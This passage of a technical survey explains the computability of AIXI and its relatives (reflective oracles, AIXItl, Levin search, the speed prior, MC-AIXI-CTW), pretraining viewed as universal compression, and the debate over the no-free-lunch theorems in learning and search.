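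Their recursive value function counts each reward when it arrives, whatever happens later. If no rewards are negative, looking further ahead can only add to the total, so a computer can approximate that total from below. The recursive version gets the 1 in the example. For any universal machine, some ε-optimal version of it is limit computable.

The recursive version treats a program that stops as the agent's death. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that stopping could instead mean that this hypothesis makes no further predictions, in which case a cautious agent might assume the worst about what follows. In their example, a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a risky action gives 2 but has a one-in-two chance each time of ending the environment before the reward arrives. Suppose the first reward counts for a half, the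 next for a quarter, and so on. Always playing safe is then worth 1, and always taking the risk is worth 2/3 if the end means death. But if the end means only ignorance and 1 is the lowest possible reward, the agent is guaranteed at least 1 a step afterwards, so always taking the risk is worth 4/3 and is the better choice.

If 0 is a possible reward and none are negative, the worst continuation gives no further reward, so both interpretations give the same value. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the cautious value is approximable from below for any continuous measure of how good a history is, such as a sum of rewards, if that measure is itself approximable from below. With negative rewards, the value under the death interpretation may not be approximable from below, because death ends the losses. Their theorem doesn't directly improve on the 2015 result for AIXI, which needed only limit-computable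 values.

### What limit computability leaves out

Hutter's 2003 description of AIXI as asymptotically computable is consistent with the later results because he was writing about an agent with a finite lifetime. For such an agent, the value of each action is limit computable, so a program's choice settles on AIXI's action unless there is a tie, and allowing a tolerance of ε resolves ties. The later result that AIXI isn't even limit computable applies to the usual definition, which has an infinite lifetime.

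For any one finite lifetime m, AIXI's whole policy fits in a finite table, so in principle some program contains the table and outputs the right actions. Leike and Hutter avoid this trivial case by requiring a single program that works for every m.

A limit-computable quantity is much less useful than a computable one. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) distinguish quantities that a program can approximate to any precision chosen in advance from those it approximates to a precision nobody knows. Pi belongs to the first group, because we can ask for 100 digits and the program stops once it has them. A program that approximates AIXI would keep revising its answer, with no sign of when the answer was good. No program could calculate how long to wait, because we could then run the approximation for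 that long and the quantity would be computable.

Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent must be limit computable, because otherwise the theory would be useless as a guide to practical research. This requirement is very weak, since a method that takes longer than the age of the universe to give a good answer could still meet it.

### AIXI can't model itself

AIXI's hypotheses include every computable environment, but AIXI itself isn't computable. If the environment contains a second AIXI, the true environment isn't among the first AIXI's hypotheses, and the theorem that its predictions converge to the truth no longer applies. AIXI can still represent any agent that runs on a computer, because such an agent is a program.

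Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating them. AIXI's policy is fixed and nothing in the environment can overwrite it, whereas a Gödel machine is a program designed to rewrite its own code. A real AI system is part of the world it acts on, and it runs on physical hardware that its own actions or somebody else's could change.

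The most obvious repair is to apply Solomonoff's prior to the whole history, so that AIXI predicts its own actions in the same way as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent "joint AIXI" and show that it can fail in a simple environment where each percept copies the agent's last action. For some incomputable series of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the correct percepts falls to zero, while the probability that ordinary AIXI assigns to them stays above some positive number.

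It isn't clear how serious this failure is. In the proof, an adversary chooses the actions, and joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself. Wyeth and Hutter also prove that joint AIXI's predictions converge to the truth in every deterministic computable environment that never ends, provided the predicted probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Whether anything similar holds for random environments is an open question.

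If two agents try to predict each other by running each other's programs, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and neither simulation ever finishes. Adding the other agent's strategy to each agent's list of hypotheses doesn't necessarily help. With a longer list, an agent's own best strategy may change, and then the other agent's list is out of date. Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem. Solving it means finding a large class of strategies that includes the best strategies for agents who believe that everyone else's strategy comes from that class.

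### Reflective oracles

One solution uses reflective oracles, mentioned earlier in connection with AIQI. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced them in 2015. Unlike a halting oracle, a reflective oracle can answer questions about programs that consult it. Given a program, an input and a number p, it reports whether the program will output 1 on that input with a probability greater than p. The answer must be correct if the probability is above or below p, but may be random if the probability is exactly p.

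The randomness matters for a program that queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, so the answer is wrong. If the oracle always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so the answer is also wrong. But if the oracle tosses a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2. This equals the threshold in the query, so a random answer is allowed.

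Some programs never output anything. The oracle treats them as if they did, dividing the missing probability between the outputs 0 and 1 in some way that keeps its answers consistent.

An agent can use such an oracle to maintain a mixture over all the environments that programs with the oracle can produce. This agent, called reflective AIXI, is itself a program with access to the oracle, so its hypotheses include worlds that contain copies of it. Ties are no longer a problem, because when two actions are equally good, the oracle's random answer still selects a best one. The diagonal proof no longer applies either, because an environment that simulates the agent may not get the same random choice as the agent.

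Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, showed that some reflective oracles are limit computable. An ordinary program with access to random bits can therefore approach reflective AIXI's behaviour, although nobody knows how long this takes. Wyeth and Hutter note that this is better than any result shown for the original, exactly optimal AIXI.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein also applied reflective oracles to games, and Wyeth and colleagues later gave more complete proofs. There are limit-computable strategies, based on Thompson sampling, that players can use in any computable multiplayer game, even if they don't know the rules at first. If everyone uses them, the probability that a given player's strategy is within ε of the best response to the others converges to 1. When every player's strategy is this close to the best response, the players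 are in an ε-Nash equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues also proved that Bayesian agents who know the rules and repeat the same game for ever reach such an equilibrium without Thompson sampling.

### Agents that predict their own actions

Reflective AIXI can model copies of itself, but it still treats its own choices as separate from the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) drops this separation by defining agents whose hypotheses are whole "universes". Each universe is a program that produces the agent's actions as well as its percepts, so the agent's own actions are also evidence about which universe it is in.

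This can change how an agent treats others that resemble it. Suppose two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets a reward of 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. Standard game theory recommends defecting, because it gives a higher reward whatever the other player does. An embedded agent that is certain it is playing against an exact copy expects the copy to make the same choice, so it compares 3 with 1 and cooperates. With these rewards, a less certain agent also does better in expectation by cooperating, as long as it thinks the other player will match its choice with a probability above 5/7.

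This way of reasoning, called evidential decision theory, is controversial. Causal decision theorists object that one player's choice doesn't cause the other's, so it shouldn't count as a reason to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential version partly because it allows this kind of cooperation and partly because it fits how current AI models predict sequences.

A preference for short programs makes such similarities more likely from the start. If describing an agent takes 1,000 bits, describing two unrelated agents of that size takes about 2,000, but describing two copies takes only slightly more than 1,000. Meulemans and colleagues prove that Solomonoff's prior always links agents and environments in this way, and that the link can be arbitrarily strong, for any universal machine.

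Meulemans and colleagues offer two ways to include such agents in their own hypotheses. One uses reflective oracles, and the other uses a new device called a reflective universal inductor, a universal mixture over programs that can query the mixture's own predictions. They prove that such a mixture exists. Unlike a reflective oracle, it gives no made-up probability to programs that never output anything. But all agents have to share the same prior, and each can consult the device only a limited number of times per action, which rules out exact planning over an infinite future.

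An agent that includes itself among its hypotheses can still behave badly. Meulemans and colleagues show this by adapting the dogmatic priors described earlier. For some universal machines, an agent that always plans the same number of steps ahead never learns to act optimally by its own beliefs, even though its hypotheses include the true universe. They avoid this by letting the agent plan further ahead as it gets older.

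All of these agents have unlimited computing power. Wyeth and Hutter consider this a serious limitation of reflective AIXI and say it is unclear how such an agent would treat recursive self-improvement. A real system might benefit from rewriting itself to reach the same decisions with less computation, but an agent with unlimited computing power would gain nothing from that.

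## How close do computable versions of AIXI come, and at what cost?

Several people have designed or built computable versions of AIXI. The versions with the strongest guarantees would take far too long to run, and the best-known version that has been run learned to play small games and navigate mazes.

### AIXItl

Hutter designed the first computable version of AIXI, called AIXItl. It searches through programs that choose actions, whereas AIXI weighs programs that model the environment. It considers only programs that are at most l bits long and choose each action within t steps. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of its total future reward, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate.

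On its own, this rule would favour exaggeration, because a program that always output an estimate of a billion would win every time. AIXItl therefore admits a program only if there is a proof that its estimates never exceed the expected reward that AIXI's mixture assigns to its behaviour. The procedure is as follows:

1. Write out every string of P bits, check which strings are valid proofs that some program never overestimates, and keep those programs.
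2. Discard any program longer than l bits.
3. Run each remaining program on the history so far. If it takes more than t steps, count its estimate as zero.
4. Take the action with the highest estimate, receive the next percept, and go back to step 3.

Programs can pass the first step even though AIXI's expected rewards are incomputable. If no rewards are negative, a program can approximate the expected rewards from below for a fixed time and output the total so far. This total may be much too low, but it is never too high.

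AIXItl runs about 2^l programs for t steps each, so choosing one action takes about t × 2^l steps. If l is 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, each program can be only as long as a sentence or two of plain text, but there are about 10^301 of them. If a billion computers each ran a billion programs a second, AIXItl would need more than 10^275 years to choose one action. It searches for proofs only once, but that search takes about P² × 2^P steps, and Hutter expects P to be much larger than l.

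AIXItl's estimate is always at least as high as that of any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. The guarantee doesn't cover programs that act well but lack such a proof. For example, a program might play excellent chess but have no short proof that its position is worth anything. AIXItl can also switch programs from one step to the next, which Hutter compares to taking over another player's chess game halfway through.

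Hutter used an example of encrypted messages to show how much of the difficulty is computational. Suppose an agent has to decode messages encrypted using a known product of two large primes. The decoding rule is short, since it only has to factor the product and apply a standard formula, so AIXI would need very little data to learn it. But finding the factors would take an impractical amount of computing, so AIXItl could not decode the messages, though AIXI could. Hutter concluded that AIXItl could work at best in toy environments, and that removing the factor of 2^l without giving up universality would almost certainly be very difficult.

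### Levin search and the fastest algorithm for everything

AIXItl belongs to a family of methods that try all programs at once. The oldest is Levin search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973 for problems whose answers are easy to check, such as factoring a number. It runs every program in parallel, gives a program of l bits a 2^(−l) share of the computing time, and checks each output until one is correct. If some program of l bits finds and checks an answer in T steps, Levin search needs at most 2^l × T steps.

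The factor 2^l doesn't depend on the size of the problem. So if P equals NP, Levin search finds a satisfying assignment for any satisfiable 3-SAT formula in polynomial time, even if nobody has discovered a fast algorithm. But the factor can be enormous. If a 20-bit program solves the problem in one second, Levin search is guaranteed to finish within about 12 days. If the shortest program that fast has 100 bits, which is still tiny, the bound rises to 4 × 10^22 years.

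Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, reduced this factor to 5. His method starts with any correct program for a problem, however slow, and runs three processes side by side:

- The first, with 10 per cent of the computing time, goes through all possible proofs. It looks for proofs that some other program always gives the same answers within a stated time.
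- The second, also with 10 per cent, calculates those time limits for the input at hand.
- The third, with 80 per cent, runs whichever program currently has the lowest limit. It restarts with twice as many steps whenever it runs out.

For any program p that has such a proof, the total time on an input x is at most

5 · t(x) + d · b(x) + c

where t(x) is p's proven time limit and b(x) is the time needed to calculate that limit. The constants d and c depend on p but not on x. Calculating a limit such as 2n³ takes almost no time, so on large enough inputs the method is at most about five times slower than p's proven limit. The restriction to programs with proofs is necessary, because Manuel Blum showed in the 1960s that some problems have no fastest program at all.

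The difficulty is the size of c, which covers the search for the proof. For a proof of L bits, c is roughly 40 × 2^(L+1) × L² steps, or about 10^309 when L is 1,000.

Multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the schoolbook method takes about 2n³ steps. Suppose a much faster method takes n² log n steps and its proof is 1,000 bits long. Hutter's bound is lower than the schoolbook method's running time only if n is above roughly 10^103, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. For any matrix anyone will ever multiply, the proof search would find nothing in time. The program would finish with the schoolbook method it started from, taking up to five times as long as running that method directly. Algorithms that are faster only on inputs too large ever to occur are called galactic algorithms.

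Hutter offered his result partly as a warning that the usual notation for running times hides constants. He also suggested that a better theorem prover than blind enumeration could make c smaller. Genewein and colleagues mention later AI systems that take a similar approach to particular problems. These systems evolve faster matrix-multiplication algorithms by using a trained model to propose promising programs, but they have no guarantee like Hutter's.

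### The speed prior

Another approach is to change the prior so that slow programs count for less. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, proposed the first version. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, studied it along with a simpler variant:

S(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t(p, x), summed over the programs p that print x

where t(p, x) is the number of steps that p takes to print x. Doubling a program's running time now costs it as much weight as adding one bit to its length. Suppose one program has 100 bits and takes a trillion steps, and another has 120 bits and takes a thousand. Solomonoff's prior gives the shorter program about a million times as much weight. The speed prior gives the faster one about a thousand times as much.

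Under the speed prior, the strings that no program can print within t steps have a total weight of at most 1/t. A computer can therefore ignore very slow programs and still bound the error, which makes the prior computable.

Unlike Solomonoff's predictor, it cannot learn every computable pattern with a fixed number of mistakes. Suppose a 100-bit program prints the first n bits of a sequence in n² steps. After a million bits, the program's weight has fallen to about 2^(−140), so by the same halving argument as for Solomonoff's predictor, it makes at most about 140 mistakes, only 40 more than Solomonoff's limit of 100. But if the program needs 2ⁿ steps, the limit is 100 + n mistakes in n predictions, which guarantees nothing.

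Filan and colleagues proved that their variant has a similar bound for partly random sequences, if a polynomial-time program can estimate the true probabilities to within a constant factor. Nobody knew whether Schmidhuber's version had such a bound.

The speed prior still takes a very long time to compute. The known methods take exponential time for Schmidhuber's version and doubly exponential time for the variant. Doubly exponential time grows like 2^(2ⁿ), which is already about 10^308 when n is 10. Filan and colleagues proved that neither version is computable in polynomial time in general, but if the data come from a polynomial-time program, Schmidhuber's version takes only polynomial time and the variant takes exponential time.

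### MC-AIXI-CTW, an approximation that ran

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) gave up universality to build an agent that worked on an ordinary workstation. The agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, uses Monte Carlo tree search (MC) instead of exhaustive planning and context-tree weighting (CTW) instead of the universal prior.

CTW predicts each bit from the bits just before it. Its hypotheses are trees of rules, such as "if the last bit was 1, use this probability; if it was 0, look one bit further back". Each tree uses at most the last D bits, and simpler trees start with more weight. Even when D is 5, there are 458,330 possible trees, and each increase of 1 in D roughly squares that number.

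CTW avoids going through the trees one by one. It keeps a single full tree of depth D and counts how many zeros and ones followed each recent context. At each branching node, it gives half the weight to the hypothesis that looking further back helps and half to the hypothesis that it doesn't. Combining these halves from the bottom up gives exactly the same answer as averaging over all the trees. A new bit changes only the D + 1 nodes that match the current context.

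Take the digits 0101010 and let D be 1, so that only the previous digit can affect the next one. The first digit serves only as context for the second. If the previous digit doesn't matter, the order of the remaining three zeros and three ones is irrelevant, and CTW gives those six digits a probability of about 0.005. If it does matter, a 1 has followed every 0 and a 0 has followed every 1, and the probability is about 0.098. Each hypothesis started with half of the weight, so the second now has 95 per cent of it. CTW predicts that the next digit is a 1 with probability 0.86.

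The agent then uses this model to plan. Tic-tac-toe has 9 actions and 19,683 possible observations, so an exhaustive search nine steps ahead would cover about 10^47 futures. Monte Carlo tree search instead simulates a few hundred or a few thousand of them. In each simulation, it picks actions, draws the percepts from the CTW model and records the total reward. It favors actions that did well in earlier simulations, but also tries ones it has rarely simulated. When the time is up, the agent takes the action with the highest average total reward.

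Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine problems. For eight of them, they report how much experience and computing it needed to perform at or near the best possible level:

| Problem | Steps of experience | Simulations per action | Seconds per action | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with four cells | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 |
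| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 |
| 4-by-4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

The rewards are on different scales, so the rows can't be compared. In the tiger problem, one door hides a tiger and the other hides gold. Opening the door with the gold gives a reward of 10, and opening the one with the tiger gives −100. Listening gives −1 and reveals the tiger's position correctly 85 per cent of the time. In the extended version, the agent starts on a chair, can hear the tiger only while seated and has to stand up before it opens a door. Kuhn poker uses three cards, and the best possible average reward against a perfect opponent is 1/18, or about 0.06. The tic-tac-toe opponent moved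 at random.

The agent did as well as or better than two other learning algorithms on all of these problems, but most required little planning. When Veness and colleagues replaced the tree search with a much simpler method that doesn't build a tree, the scores barely changed, except in extended tiger, where the average score fell from 3.97 to −0.97.

The ninth problem was a version of Pac-Man in which the agent saw only its immediate surroundings. The agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run away from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase them after eating a power pill. It sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with nothing in sight. This may be partly because the model looked back only 96 bits, which is less than four steps at 26 bits per step.

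The agent also lost AIXI's way of exploring, because it looked only 2 to 12 steps ahead and so had little time to benefit from what it learned. Veness and colleagues had to make it act at random, almost always at first and then less and less. They also thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound, because its trees would need far too much experience.

In 2026, Kim and Lee tested a computable version of AIQI, their model-free agent, against MC-AIXI-CTW. It also uses CTW, but to predict returns directly, so it doesn't need to simulate futures. For the same computing time, it earned more than MC-AIXI-CTW on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4-by-4 grid. MC-AIXI-CTW ran 200 simulations per action in the two games and 40 on the grid, where Kim and Lee had reduced the number to keep the running time manageable. With far more computing, MC-AIXI-CTW can still play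 optimally.

The experiment tests AIQI's guarantee only loosely. Kim and Lee used only 9 or 13 levels of return, compared with 10,000 in the earlier example, and kept the rate of random actions at 1 per cent or more, at least 100 times the rate allowed in that example. Veness and colleagues had already used these test problems more than fifteen years earlier. Over the same period, other researchers developed large neural networks. In one of Genewein and colleagues' examples, such networks can help port a 500,000-line program to another language in under two weeks.

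### Is pretraining an approximation of universal induction?

Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that Universal AI theory is not the main driver of modern AI, but they argue that it may help explain why modern AI works. Developers first pretrain a language model by adjusting a large neural network until it is good at predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. Genewein and colleagues suggest that pretraining can be viewed as "a resource-bounded approximation of universal compression".

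The better a predictor is, the better it can compress text. If it gives probability q to the word that comes next, a standard coding method can store that word in about log₂(1/q) bits. A thousand words that each had probability 1/4 take about 2,000 bits. If a better predictor gave each word probability 1/2, they would take about 1,000. Pretraining minimises this number of bits, known as log loss, so it makes the network better at compressing its training text.

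Solomonoff's predictor is the ideal case, because it can compress to about K bits any sequence that a K-bit program prints, however long the sequence is. A neural network can't run every program, but it may learn many of the regularities that short programs would capture. Training it takes a lot of computation, but each later prediction needs only one pass through the network, whereas Solomonoff's method would have to weigh all the programs again.

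Genewein and colleagues add that, in theory, most of AIXI's computation can be moved into the predictor. They also cite a proposal that this kind of training could in principle reach the universal limit, an idea related to later work on networks trained on data from universal machines. Both ideas assume that the network can represent the right predictor and that training can find it.

AIXI requires planning as well as good prediction. Developers now add something like planning to models by letting them search before they answer, connecting them to tools and training them further with rewards. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how closely any of this matches AIXI's planning. They also list robust planning, continual learning and very long tasks as weaknesses of today's models. In theory, AIXI has none of these weaknesses, because it considers its whole history and updates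 its probabilities after every percept.

They call their arguments "neither complete nor conclusive" because nobody fully understands the limits of current methods, and fundamental flaws may yet appear. There are at least two specific gaps. The first is that a guarantee about prediction doesn't carry over to action. With the dogmatic prior, an agent can have an excellent predictor and still never try the action that would correct its beliefs. Genewein and colleagues suggest that the choice of universal machine may matter in practice, and that training on as much data from interesting sources as possible may be the remedy. That would give a network a more useful starting point than an arbitrary machine, but it wouldn't ensure good exploration.

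The second gap is the amount of computation required. The argument implies that networks should get closer to the ideal as they grow, but it doesn't show how quickly. AIXItl also gets closer to AIXI with more computation, and each extra bit of program length doubles the amount it needs. The theory doesn't show how much less computation a neural network needs to make similar progress. Developers have to measure that by training larger models, and the results apply to the kinds of data and tasks they used.

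## Do the no-free-lunch theorems rule out a general learner?

If pretraining does resemble universal induction, one learning method could work on very different kinds of data. The no-free-lunch theorems don't rule out such a method, though people often cite them as proof that each kind of problem needs its own learner. They do rule out a learner that does well on every logically possible problem. But nearly all of those problems are noise, and a learner could fail on the noise and still be general in the ordinary sense.

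### The theorem for learning

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, considered learners that are given the labels of some inputs and have to guess the rest, where the possible inputs and labels are finite in number. A learner can be any fixed rule that turns labelled examples into guesses. Wolpert counted errors only on unseen inputs, because a learner could get the others right by memorising them. He showed that every learner does equally well when its results are averaged over all possible ways to label the inputs, with equal weight on each. If there are two labels, each learner gets half of its guesses right on average.

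We can check this by hand with an example adapted from *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021). A bowl of oatmeal is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl, each either tasty or not. Suppose we have tried five kinds, and the two hot ones were tasty but the three cold ones weren't. Two hot kinds and one cold kind remain.

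There are 2³ = 8 ways to label the remaining kinds, and all of them fit the data. The table shows how many of the three labels each of three learners gets right. One learner guesses that hot bowls are tasty and cold ones aren't, another guesses the opposite, and the last guesses that nothing is tasty.

| Cold kind | Hot kind A | Hot kind B | "Hot is tasty" | "Cold is tasty" | "Nothing is tasty" |
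|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not tasty | not tasty | not tasty | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| not tasty | not tasty | tasty | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| not tasty | tasty | not tasty | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| not tasty | tasty | tasty | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| tasty | not tasty | not tasty | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| tasty | not tasty | tasty | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| tasty | tasty | not tasty | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| tasty | tasty | tasty | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total out of 24 | | | 12 | 12 | 12 |

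Any other learner would also score 12. Each untried kind is tasty in four of the eight rows and not tasty in the other four, so either guess is right four times. The same argument works whatever the first five bowls tasted like, and for any number of inputs.

The result also requires all wrong guesses to count equally. Wolpert noted that learners can differ under other measures, such as squared error. If "tasty" is 1 and "not tasty" is 0, a learner that always guesses 1/2 has a squared error of 1/4 every time, while one that guesses 0 or 1 averages 1/2. The first learner does better, even though it has learned nothing from the data.

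One of Wolpert's examples compares cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning methods, with "anti-cross-validation". Both hold back part of the data and test each method on that part, but cross-validation picks the method with the fewest errors and anti-cross-validation picks the one with the most. On the uniform average, the two do equally well. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) admits that it is hard to produce a problem on which anti-cross-validation does better, or to imagine a scientist who would prefer it.

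### The theorem for search

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a similar result for algorithms that search for the best of many options. A problem f assigns a cost to each of finitely many points, and there are finitely many possible costs. At each step the algorithm picks a new point, based on the points and costs it has already seen. Its performance Φ after m steps can be any function of the costs it has found, such as the lowest one. For any two algorithms A and B,

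Σ E(Φ | f, m, A) = Σ E(Φ | f, m, B), where both sums run over all problems f

Here E(Φ | f, m, A) is A's expected performance on f after m steps. The two sums are equal because, whichever new point an algorithm picks, every cost occurs there equally often across the problems consistent with the costs seen so far. Suppose three boxes each contain either a prize or nothing, which makes eight possible arrangements. An algorithm that opens two boxes finds at least one prize in six of the eight, whichever boxes it opens. Across all problems, an algorithm that moves towards high costs likewise finds low ones as often as one that moves towards low costs.

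The theorem measures an algorithm's effort only by how many different points it has tried, not by how much computing it needs to choose them. It also applies only to algorithms that learn about a problem by sampling points. Wolpert and Macready exclude branch and bound, a method that uses the scores of partial solutions to rule out many candidates at once. For a similar reason, the theorem doesn't cover a 3-SAT solver that reads the clauses.

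The average doesn't have to include every possible problem. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, describe the condition for a tie on any finite set of equally likely problems. All algorithms perform equally well on average if and only if shuffling the costs among the points always produces another problem in the set. The condition holds if a single prize is equally likely to be in any of the three boxes. It fails for a set of landscapes where neighbouring points have similar heights, because shuffling can put peaks next to valleys. Igel and Toussaint consider it unlikely that the kinds of problem people meet in practice satisfy the condition.

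### Nearly all possible problems are noise

To see what the uniform average assumes, write the labels of n inputs as a string of n bits. There are 2ⁿ such strings. Compressing one of them by more than k bits requires a program shorter than n − k bits, and the number of those programs is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−k−1) = 2^(n−k) − 1

Each program prints at most one of the strings, so fewer than one string in 2^k has a program more than k bits shorter than the string itself.

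Of all the ways to label 1,000 inputs, fewer than one in a million can be produced by a program more than 20 bits shorter than the labelling itself. Fewer than one in 10^30 has a program that saves more than 100 bits, a tenth of the total. With many inputs, a rule like "hot bowls are tasty" would save nearly all the bits, so labellings that follow such rules have almost no weight in the average, and nearly all the weight is on labellings with no pattern to learn.

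The uniform average also makes past data irrelevant. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) point out in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* that, under this assumption, a green sky tomorrow would be just as likely as a blue one even after a thousand years of blue skies. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a 1995 analysis by Rao and colleagues, who concluded that the uniform average describes a universe in which learning is impossible, so it isn't surprising that all learners are equally good there.

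In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2024), Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues used compressibility to prove a no-free-lunch theorem. A classifier that predicts labels better can compress them further, but random labels almost never compress. With a million random yes-or-no labels, for example, there is a very high probability that no classifier describable in 10,000 bits can save more than about 0.01 bits per label. They then compressed the labels of real datasets, including standard image collections, by far more than chance could plausibly explain.

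Wolpert describes the uniform distribution as a tool for proving results about other distributions. He doesn't claim that the world is uniformly random. A learner's average performance weights its performance on each problem by that problem's probability, so a learner does well if it is good at the problems that are likely to occur. Evidence that the real distribution isn't uniform doesn't show which learner suits it.

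Wolpert is right about this, but he also makes a weaker argument. He proves that search algorithms still perform equally well on average over all distributions of problems, instead of over the problems themselves, and argues that this makes the uniform distribution typical. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the uniform weighting of distributions is just as questionable. The average of all those distributions is the uniform distribution over problems, so Wolpert is making the same assumption as before.

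### A free lunch under the universal prior

Lattimore and Hutter replaced the uniform average with Solomonoff's universal prior, which favours labellings with short programs. They proved that, with enough inputs, some learner that sees all but a fixed number of them gets fewer than half of its guesses wrong on average.

If every label their learner has seen is 1, it guesses that every unseen label is 1 too. The labelling with only 1s has a short program, so its probability stays above a fixed δ however many inputs there are. The program for a labelling with a 0 among the few unseen inputs has to specify where the 0 is, so that labelling's probability shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. When all the seen labels are 1, the learner is therefore almost certainly right about the rest. In all other cases it can at least match a coin toss, so its average error is below one half.

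Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak". If δ is one in a thousand, for instance, the proof guarantees an error rate of about 49.95 per cent. They do much better with a learner that picks the simplest labelling consistent with the examples. Suppose there are n inputs, the learner sees a small fraction θ of their labels, and a program of K bits can compute the true labels from the inputs. Then the learner's error rate on the rest is at most roughly

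2K / (θn)

if n is large and the set of inputs is simple. Take a million inputs, a 100-bit rule and a random tenth of the labels. Even if we include the constants that this formula leaves out, which Lattimore and Hutter put at a few hundred bits each, the learner gets less than 1 per cent of the remaining labels wrong. For random labels, K is about a million and the bound guarantees nothing.

The examples have to be varied as well. Suppose the inputs are the sixteen four-bit strings from 0000 to 1111, the label is the first bit, and the learner sees only the first eight. Their labels are all 0, so the simplest hypothesis is that every label is 0, which is wrong for the other eight. If we had decided whether to show each input by tossing a coin, the learner would probably have found the right rule.

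No program can carry out this method exactly, because finding the simplest labelling is incomputable. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that ordinary compression software might provide a usable approximation. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) applies the same approach to search.

Wolpert answers that Lattimore and Hutter haven't refuted his theorem, because they have assumed a different prior. He is right, and the disagreement is about whether their prior deserves special status. Lattimore and Hutter call it universal because it favours structure in general over any one kind of structure. But what counts as simple depends on the programming language, as it does for AIXI.

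Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, take this problem seriously. In their example, a function turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into another number in that range, and we know that it leaves 4, 8 and 11 unchanged. Most people would guess that it leaves every number unchanged. But the function

x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), keeping only the remainder after division by 19

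also fits, and it turns 0 into 9. If a programming language had a short name for this function and no short way to write x, then the stranger function would be the simpler one.

Ebtekar and colleagues therefore abandon absolute simplicity and favour programs that are short given everything the learner already has access to. "Text of Hamlet", for example, is an adequate description only for someone who already has the play. They prove that another predictor can beat this version of Solomonoff's method only to the extent that the other predictor's code contains extra information about the data. They still agree with Wolpert that useful predictions require a bias that doesn't come from the data, and they extend the point to learning from earlier problems.

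### Limits that don't depend on an average

Some limits on learning remain even if we reject the uniform average. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains one that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence in which each bit is one the predictor gave a probability of at most 1/2. A program can produce this sequence by running the predictor, but the predictor never learns it, so no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. Solomonoff's method escapes this argument only because it is incomputable. Sterkenburg adds that even assuming that nature produces only computable sequences is a restriction, and a hard one to evaluate.

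Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, compared a learner's successes and failures without assigning probabilities to them. His learners see an endless sequence of bits and guess each one before it appears. A learner succeeds on a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. After that point its guesses determine the rest of the sequence, so each finite beginning has at most one continuation that the learner predicts perfectly. All the finite beginnings can be put in an infinite list, and therefore so can all the learner's successes. No such list can contain every infinite sequence of bits, so the learner fails on far more sequences than it succeeds on.

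Belot also considered learners that may keep making mistakes, as long as the proportion of wrong guesses falls to zero. Such a learner succeeds on too many sequences to list, but those sequences are still rare in another sense. If a friend and an enemy of the learner take turns adding bits to the sequence, the enemy can use every turn to contradict the learner's guesses until more than half of its guesses so far are wrong. The proportion then never falls to zero, whatever the friend does. Mathematicians call a set meagre if the enemy can always keep the sequence out of it in such a game. Belot proved a computable version of this result, in which programs produce both the guesses and the sequence.

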